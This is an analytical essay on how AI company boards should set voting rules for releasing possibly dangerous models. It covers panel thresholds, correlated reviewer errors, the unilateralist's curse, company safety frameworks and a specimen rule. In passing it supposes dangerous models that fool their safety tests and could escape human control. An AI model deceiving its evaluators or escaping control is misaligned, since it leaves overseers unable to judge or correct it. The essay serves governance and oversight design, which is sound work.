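*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) compares organisations that accept a project as soon as one reviewer approves it (polyarchies), organisations in which every reviewer must approve (hierarchies), and committees that require some number in between. Giving each expert a veto makes the board a hierarchy. If the board in the example were a polyarchy, and approved a model as soon as one expert did, it would stop only 0.6% of dangerous models.

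A majority rule is best in the special case where reviewers are equally likely to make either error and an unscreened project is worth nothing on average. An organisation should require more than a majority of approvals if unscreened projects lose money on average and its reviewers approve bad projects more often than they reject good ones. The ten reviewers miss 40% of dangers but object to only 5% of safe models, so the second condition holds. With the costs of the running case, the first holds whenever w is above 18.4%.

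In an earlier paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), the same two economists thought the conditions that favour polyarchies were more plausible. That may well be true of a firm choosing among many modest investments, but in the running case a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

A board that grows from ten reviewers to 20 should require more objections to trigger the default. Sah and Stiglitz showed that the number of approvals required should grow with the committee, but by less than the committee does, so some of the increase should go to the number of objections. With 20 reviewers of the same quality and an even chance that a model is dangerous, the best trigger is five objections. A board that kept it at three would hold 7.5% of safe models instead of 1.2%.

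A company that uses a veto can also consult its reviewers one at a time and stop at the first objection. It would then need an average of 1.7 reviews for a dangerous model and eight for a safe one. This saves work but takes longer, because each reviewer has to wait for the one before.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Much of people's confidence in large panels goes back to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose all voters have the same chance of being right, that chance is above 50%, and their errors are independent. As the group grows, the probability that its majority is right rises toward 100%. A majority of the ten reviewers catches 63% of dangers, while a majority of 101 such reviewers would catch about 98%.

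A particular vote can be much less reliable than Condorcet's jury theorem implies. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives an example with 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8 to 6. Directors should therefore see the vote count as well as the result.

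Independence is the harder condition to meet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), people who never speak to each other can still make the same errors if they share evidence, methods or surroundings. Reviewers at an AI company may read the same test logs, have learned from the same papers and depend on the same employer. If they fear dismissal, several may keep quiet at once.

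Dietrich and List (2004) show in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that as a jury with shared evidence grows, its chance of being right approaches only the chance that the evidence is not misleading. They think many expert panels share evidence in this way.

Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of fooling the tests that all ten reviewers rely on. Each reviewer objects 73.75% of the time when the tests work, but only 5% of the time when they are fooled, the same rate as for a safe model. One reviewer alone still catches 60% of dangerous models. The panel now catches 88% if one objection triggers the default and 80% if it takes three. If the model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, the average loss with a trigger of three rises from $30m to about $402m, and no other trigger does better. Adding thousands of reviewers and deciding by majority would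 still catch only 80%, because they would all rely on the same tests.

Unanimous approval is also much weaker evidence if the model can fool the tests. Ten approvals then reduce the probability of danger from 50% to only about 17%, compared with about 0.02% if the reviewers' errors are independent. In the running case, full release requires w below 13.8%, so the board should choose limited release even though nobody objected.

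Researchers have measured such shared errors in panels of AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families answer questions about how pairs of sentences were related. A standard formula converts the correlation between judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × φ)

The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. In unanimous cases, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

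Human reviewers may do better, since Kohli puts human annotators at between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same kinds of question. Colleagues at one company probably have more in common than those annotators did. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. The business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge suggests that ten similar experts may be worth two or three independent ones.

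A board that can't measure how correlated its experts' errors are can still improve on a majority vote. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) adds correlated errors to Sah and Stiglitz's model and tests it on the votes of 28 language models. Majority voting gave an average loss of 60.25 on the paper's scale. Choosing the trigger according to the loss from each type of error reduced this to 52.50, even though the calculation wrongly assumed that errors were independent. Allowing for correlation reduced it only slightly further, to 50.77. The language models were checking facts, mathematics and code, so the gains may differ in size for people assessing whether a model is dangerous.

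A reviewer with different evidence helps a board more than another reviewer with the same evidence. Suppose the board replaces one of its ten reviewers with an outsider who is no more accurate but runs separate tests, and whose objection alone triggers a hold. The model can still fool the other nine, and it still takes three objections among them to trigger a hold. The board now catches 92% of dangerous models and holds 5.8% of safe ones, and its average loss falls from $402m to about $186m.

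### The unilateralist's curse

Several companies may be able to release similar models without each other's approval, in which case the most optimistic company decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this leads to too many harmful releases even if every company cares only about the common good.

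In their model, each agent estimates the value of an action with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If each has probability p of wrongly approving a harmful action, the chance that at least one of N agents takes it is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

When the true value of acting is below zero by one standard deviation of the error, the chance p that a given agent misjudges it as positive and acts is about 16%. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. Under Condorcet's conditions, the average opinion becomes more accurate as a group grows, but the highest estimate in the group moves further above the truth.

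An agent can correct for this by asking what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. In one version of the model, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. If there are two agents, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and if there are four, only on an estimate above 1. A board should likewise want more confidence before releasing a model if its rivals could release a similar one and have decided not to. It should first find out whether they held back because of the danger, since they may not have finished their model.

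When rivals have similar models, the best trigger can also be one that would be much too strict for a lone developer. Suppose five companies have the same kind of model, each with its own ten independent reviewers, and a single release would bring all the benefit and all the harm. If each company requires three objections for a hold, a dangerous model has a 6% chance of being released by at least one of them. If each gives every reviewer a veto, that chance falls to 0.05%, and all five hold a safe model only 1% of the time. If the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before review, the average loss is about $6m with vetoes and $120m with a trigger of three.

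That result depends on every company adopting the veto, and one board can't make its rivals do so. It also fits some releases better than others. Once one company has published a model's weights, a second company that publishes similar weights may add little harm. But a second hosted model brings new users and new ways to fail, and the board remains responsible for any harm its own release adds.

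Bostrom and colleagues suggest that those able to act hold a majority vote and respect the result. If they can't vote, each should act only if it expects a majority would approve. A board could apply the second suggestion by considering whether most of its competitors' safety teams would release the model.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse is less serious than it sounds and isn't a flaw in collective action as such, because agents who know they are fallible will act more cautiously. That holds for agents who do so, but managers hurrying to launch before a competitor may not.

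*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, when most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. But they add that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. Ellsberg's example gives a board good reason to protect employees who speak up, but it is a poor argument for releasing a model that the company's rivals consider dangerous.

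If any reviewer inside a company can veto a model's release, the most pessimistic reviewer decides. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the reverse form of the unilateralist's curse, and give the vetoes of the UN Security Council's permanent members as an example.

### How experts respond to a known trigger

The figures for the ten reviewers assume that they all report what they find. Sah and Stiglitz showed that, under any trigger, honest reporting is better for the organisation than reporting the opposite, provided each reviewer is more likely than not to approve a good project and to reject a bad one. But a badly chosen trigger gives even conscientious reviewers a reason to ignore their findings altogether.

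When any one of ten reviewers can veto a model, a reviewer who finds a problem may still stay silent. The objection changes the outcome only if the other nine approve. If the model was equally likely to be safe or dangerous before the review, one objection and nine approvals imply a 0.5% probability of danger, so the reviewer may conclude that the finding is a false alarm. If all ten reason this way, nobody reports anything.

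A majority trigger creates the opposite temptation, which is to object without evidence. A reviewer who has found nothing can change the outcome only if exactly five others object. Those five objections would make danger almost certain, so this reviewer should object too. With a trigger of three, neither temptation arises, because the deciding vote takes the panel from two objections to three. That raises the probability of danger from 12% to 80%, which crosses the board's cut-off of 18.4%.

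Reviewers may also have personal reasons to misreport. If only one person objects, everyone will know who stopped the launch, which encourages silence. Someone who opposes all new models can object over every small doubt. If one of the ten reviewers always objects, a board with a veto rule never releases anything, while a board with a trigger of three holds about 7% of safe models, up from 1% without that reviewer.

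Managers can influence the count by choosing who takes part. If they add ten people who never object, a majority becomes 11 out of 20, which the original ten can't reach. A fixed minimum of three protects against this, but opponents of the release could exploit it by adding people who always object. Attendance also matters if the rule counts only the members present. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier note in *How to design an AI ethics board* that a majority of a ten-member board is six votes, but only four if seven members attend. They also warn that requiring too high a majority can bias a board towards inaction. If a hold requires that majority, inaction means the release goes ahead.

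Some people may manufacture disagreement. Tobacco companies spent decades making the link between smoking and cancer look unsettled, because doubt helped them keep selling cigarettes. Under a rule that holds back a model when experts disagree, doubt would instead prevent sales, so a competitor would have a motive to create it and management would have a motive to make the experts appear to agree.

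### What a dissenter should have to provide

To discourage empty objections, the board can require anyone who objects to explain how the model would cause harm and to name a test result that would change their mind. Someone who opposes every release will find this difficult. The board also learns whether three objections rest on separate findings or on the same log entry, in which case they are worth little more than one objection.

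The requirement will also deter some honest reviewers from objecting. Suppose it halves mistaken objections, from 5% to 2.5%, but lowers the share of dangers each reviewer catches from 60% to 55%. The best trigger becomes two dissenting reviewers, and the average loss at even starting odds of danger falls from $30m to $20m. If each reviewer catches only 50%, the loss rises to $33m, and the board would do better without the requirement.

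Naming a test is often harder than naming a mechanism. Experts who believe that a model can fool its testers may not know of any test they would trust, and a rule that strictly required one would exclude them for holding the view that the board most needs to examine. The board should let them explain why no available test could resolve the disagreement instead. It should also ask reviewers who approve the model what result would make them object, since otherwise only the dissenters would have to say what would change their minds.

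Reviewers should submit their conclusions separately, before they discuss them, so that nobody simply follows the first person to speak. They can still share errors because they read the same evidence. A secret ballot also doesn't fully protect a frightened employee, because a detailed description of the harm may reveal who wrote it. If the board promises anonymity, somebody outside management should collect the objections and remove identifying details before managers see them.

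## Writing the rule before the dispute

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a default rule the company already has for its own training and testing. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get an urgent alert. They should pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The rule sets in advance what triggers it, who has the burden of proof, how strong the proof must be and what happens when time runs out, so the people on call don't have to agree on how dangerous the activity is. The description does not specify who may restart the activity, or on what evidence.

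*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices reach a level fixed in advance, so that nobody has to make that decision in a panic. A board deciding on a release usually has weeks rather than minutes, but it also needs its rule in writing before its experts disagree. If it waits, the directors will know which decision each rule leads to when they choose one, and a director who has already decided can find a respectable rule to match. In the running case with equal weights, geometric pooling leads to full release, minimax regret to limited release and the worst-case rule to a hold.

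### Expiry, override and recorded reasons

When a hold expires, the board should decide again on whatever evidence exists. An unfinished test then counts against whoever has the burden of proof, so management has a reason to finish it on time. To stop objectors from prolonging the dispute, the board can allow only one extension, and only for a named test that could change the decision.

Directors will also want a way to override the rule, since nobody can foresee every case. In the running case, replacing a limited release with a full release is worthwhile only if the board is at least 86% confident that the lower-risk group is right, which is the standard of proof it would have applied anyway. A director who wants an override should therefore have to name new evidence or a loss the calculation left out, rather than just feel more strongly about the old evidence.

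The people with the power to override must also know about the objections. The Rogers Commission found that the NASA officials who made the final decision to launch Challenger didn't know that Thiokol's engineers had opposed it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a company record every consequential decision in writing before anyone acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the result. It would also name anyone who overrode a warning. The company would later add what happened. An outside supervisor would read the full record, while the public would get a summary that left out the challengers' names so that junior staff could object safely.

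Reviewers would then judge the decision by what the record showed at the time. If they judged it by the outcome, directors might avoid hard decisions, as a surgeon might refuse the sickest patients to keep his death rate down. Directors generally have a legal duty to inform themselves before they decide, so a good record of what they considered also protects them.

Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a record of challenges achieves little if it cannot lead to action. They think the most informative figure is how many decisions changed after a challenge. If a board recorded 40 challenges and changed no decisions, its models may have been excellent or it may have disregarded the challenges, and outsiders would at least know to ask which.

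### What the companies have written down

OpenAI has two overlapping frameworks. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It said then that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

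When OpenAI is uncertain whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, it may apply the "cannot rule out" rule. Otherwise it makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", in the words of its governance framework. This standard lets the company weigh evidence that no test captures, but outsiders can't use it to predict a decision or show afterwards that one broke the rules. OpenAI also documents why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. The company can use those conditions to recognize when to reopen the question.

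The governance framework has no procedure for advisers who disagree with one another or with management. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before it reaches customers. But it says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which doesn't commit it to consulting the group every time. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure the company must be that the safeguards work.

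The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI also has a clause letting it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not rise.

Anthropic's 2025 policy left the final decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework made internal safety and compliance councils responsible for approving the company's response to a dangerous model. To allow for uncertainty, the company planned tests that would raise an alert before a model reached a dangerous level. It also wrote that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Neither company specified a default decision for cases where experts still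 disagreed.

### OpenAI's promised revision

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. The old version required safeguards for models at the Critical level during development as well as before release, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), but did not specify them. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level. When OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on September 1, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework. Not For Private Gain concluded that the company was improvising Astra's safeguards.

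A revised framework had apparently not appeared by the end of November, though OpenAI had published some material that could go into one. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It added that OpenAI was working on a framework to codify such practices.

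A board should write the clauses for the most dangerous models first. These clauses are the hardest to write and seem the least urgent, but if the board leaves them blank, somebody will have to write them while a finished model is waiting for release.

### A study of twelve frameworks

Vague commitments are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scores the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and who is responsible for the decisions. It gives a quotation, the reasoning and a suggested improvement for each score. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

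The largest gap was in governance. A company that copied the best practices would have scored 75%, but the median company scored 20%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. These faults should be relatively easy to fix, because naming the person who decides doesn't require new research.

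The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement, that they checked whether a company had made a commitment and not how good it was, and that companies may not do what they have written. They also based the criteria on a risk framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had proposed with others earlier that year, so a company could lose marks for managing a risk well but in a different way. Anthropic's 34% is also out of date, since the company replaced its policy two months later.

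### Anthropic's changed pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not make its models adequately safe. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company committed instead to publishing safety plans and regular risk reports, such as the August report that disclosed Model 2.

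Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The careful ones also lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models, so a pause by one company could leave the world less safe.

Critics answered that a promise matters most when it is hard to keep. A company with a comfortable lead gives up little by pausing, but the new policy promises no pause in a close race, where the temptation to cut corners is strongest. Chris Painter of METR, one of the outside assessors OpenAI later signed up, told Time that without fixed thresholds the danger might build gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

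Suppose, in the running case, that a rival has already released a similar model, so this company's release would bring only half the benefit and add only half the harm. Every expected value halves, so the board still needs 81.6% confidence in the lower-risk group to prefer full release to hold. That threshold falls only if the rival's release reduces the added harm by a larger proportion than the added benefit. This could be true of a model that helps criminals, if they can already use the rival's. It is much less likely for a model that might escape human control, because a second such model adds another chance of escape.

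The argument about safety research is harder to quantify. It may well be right, but any developer can make the same argument for itself, and a board has no easy way to check it. Common standards would be a better answer. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI called for them in November, partly so that cautious developers would not be at a disadvantage. Until such standards exist, each board has to decide how firmly to bind itself.

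### How firmly to commit

Companies have a legal reason to keep their promises vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1m for each violation of its own published framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. For OpenAI, these fines apply to its governance framework. Not For Private Gain calls that document a watered-down version of the older Preparedness Framework and notes, for example, that it omits the commitment to stop further development of a model that reaches the Critical level. In the running case, $1m is 0.1% of the benefit of full release, so the fine would hardly deter a company from breaking a strict rule, though it may encourage the company's lawyers to write looser rules.

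A board has good reason not to fix its percentages forever. It would have to apply them to models with very different benefits and risks, and it could not use better tests when they arrived. But it can leave the estimates open and still commit to a procedure for using them. It should be free to change that procedure too, as long as each change applies only to models whose review has not begun. A change during a dispute amounts to an override and should need the same votes. OpenAI has promised to publish material changes to its governance framework, with reasons, within 30 days, which would help outsiders notice if a company changed its procedure during a dispute.

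### A specimen rule

This rule is for a board with five directors and a panel of ten reviewers.

1. Trigger. The rule applies if at least three reviewers still object to a proposed release after everyone has shared their evidence. Each objector must explain in writing how the harm would happen.
2. Confidence. Before hearing management's recommendation, each director writes down the probability that the objectors are right. The board uses the median.
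3. Burden and standard. Management must show that the objectors are wrong, with at least 86% confidence for full release and 41% for limited release. The board recalculates these percentages for each model, using figures for benefit and harm that it approved before the review. A rival's conduct counts only if it changes those figures.
4. Reversibility. If the company could repair the harm, it may use any option that meets the standard while a test is running. If the harm would be permanent but society could recover, the company may make only a limited release during the test, and only if that meets the standard. If society could not recover, the company holds the model and restricts internal use, unless the highest estimate that survives questioning is below the board's ceiling.
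5. Test. The board orders the test most likely to change its decision, if the result is worth the delay. Someone outside the launch team runs it.
6. Expiry. The board decides again when the result arrives, or after 120 days. It may extend the default once, for a named test.
7. Override. Four directors may vote for an option that the rule forbids, for up to 90 days. Managers have no vote. Any director may order one 14-day hold.
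8. Record. Before any release, the company records the evidence, the objections and management's answers, the directors' probabilities, the votes by name, and what would change the decision. It publishes a summary within 30 days, without the objectors' names.
9. Changes. Amendments apply only to models whose review has not begun.

The percentages in clause 3 come from the running case, and the trigger of three comes from the example with ten reviewers. The time limits and the four votes are only workable figures, and another board could reasonably choose different ones.

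The median in clause 2 stops one director from blocking full release alone. If four directors write 10% and the fifth writes 100%, the average is 28%, which would rule out full release, but the median is still 10%. The drawback is that three confident directors can outvote two worried ones, however worried those two are.

### Applying the rule to the running case

Suppose three reviewers have objected, the harm would be permanent but society could recover from it, and the three-month test with 90% accuracy is available. The rule then gives these results:

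| w | Decision now | Clause that decides | After a clean result | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Limited release and test | Reversibility | Full release | Limited release |
| 50% | Limited release and test | Standard for full release | Full release | Hold |
| 70% | Hold and test | Standard for limited release | Limited release | Hold |

At w = 10%, the board is 90% confident in the lower-risk group, so full release meets the standard of proof. The reversibility clause still restricts the company to a limited release during the three-month test. This plan is worth about $583m, compared with $410m for an immediate full release without the test.

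A third plan is to release the model to everyone, run the test during the release and cut back to a limited release if the result is bad. That would be worth $625m if the company could be certain of withdrawing general access in time. But withdrawals can fail, so this is the better plan only if the directors are more than about 80% sure that the withdrawal would work. If the test would take longer than about seven and a half months, the board should skip it and release the model to everyone.

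At w = 50%, the board has enough confidence for limited release but far too little for full release, which would lose $1.55bn on average. If severe harm would cost more than about $118bn, the company would instead hold the model during the test. The reversibility clause would also lead to a hold if the directors decided that society could not recover from the harm. Holding the model for those three months would cost only about $11m, so a board unsure how to classify the harm loses little by choosing the stricter category until the result arrives.

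At w = 70%, the board is only 30% confident in the lower-risk group, which is too low even for limited release. The test is still worth ordering because a clean result would justify a limited release. Waiting for the result is worth about $48m, whereas without the test the company would hold the model all year and gain nothing. If the limited version brought 36% of the full benefit instead of 30%, limited release would meet the standard today. Management could probably find a forecast to support 36%, so clause 3 has the board approve the benefit figures before the review.

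The specimen rule makes some mistakes about w less costly, though no rule can prevent them. Suppose directors write 10% under pressure to launch, when on a calmer day they would have written 20%. If they chose the option with the highest expected value, 10% would lead to an immediate full release, which loses $80m on average if 20% is the better figure. Under the specimen rule, both figures lead to a limited release and a test, and both justify full release after a clean result. After a bad result, the directors who wrote 10% would continue the limited release when they should hold, at an average cost of about $37m over the remaining nine months.
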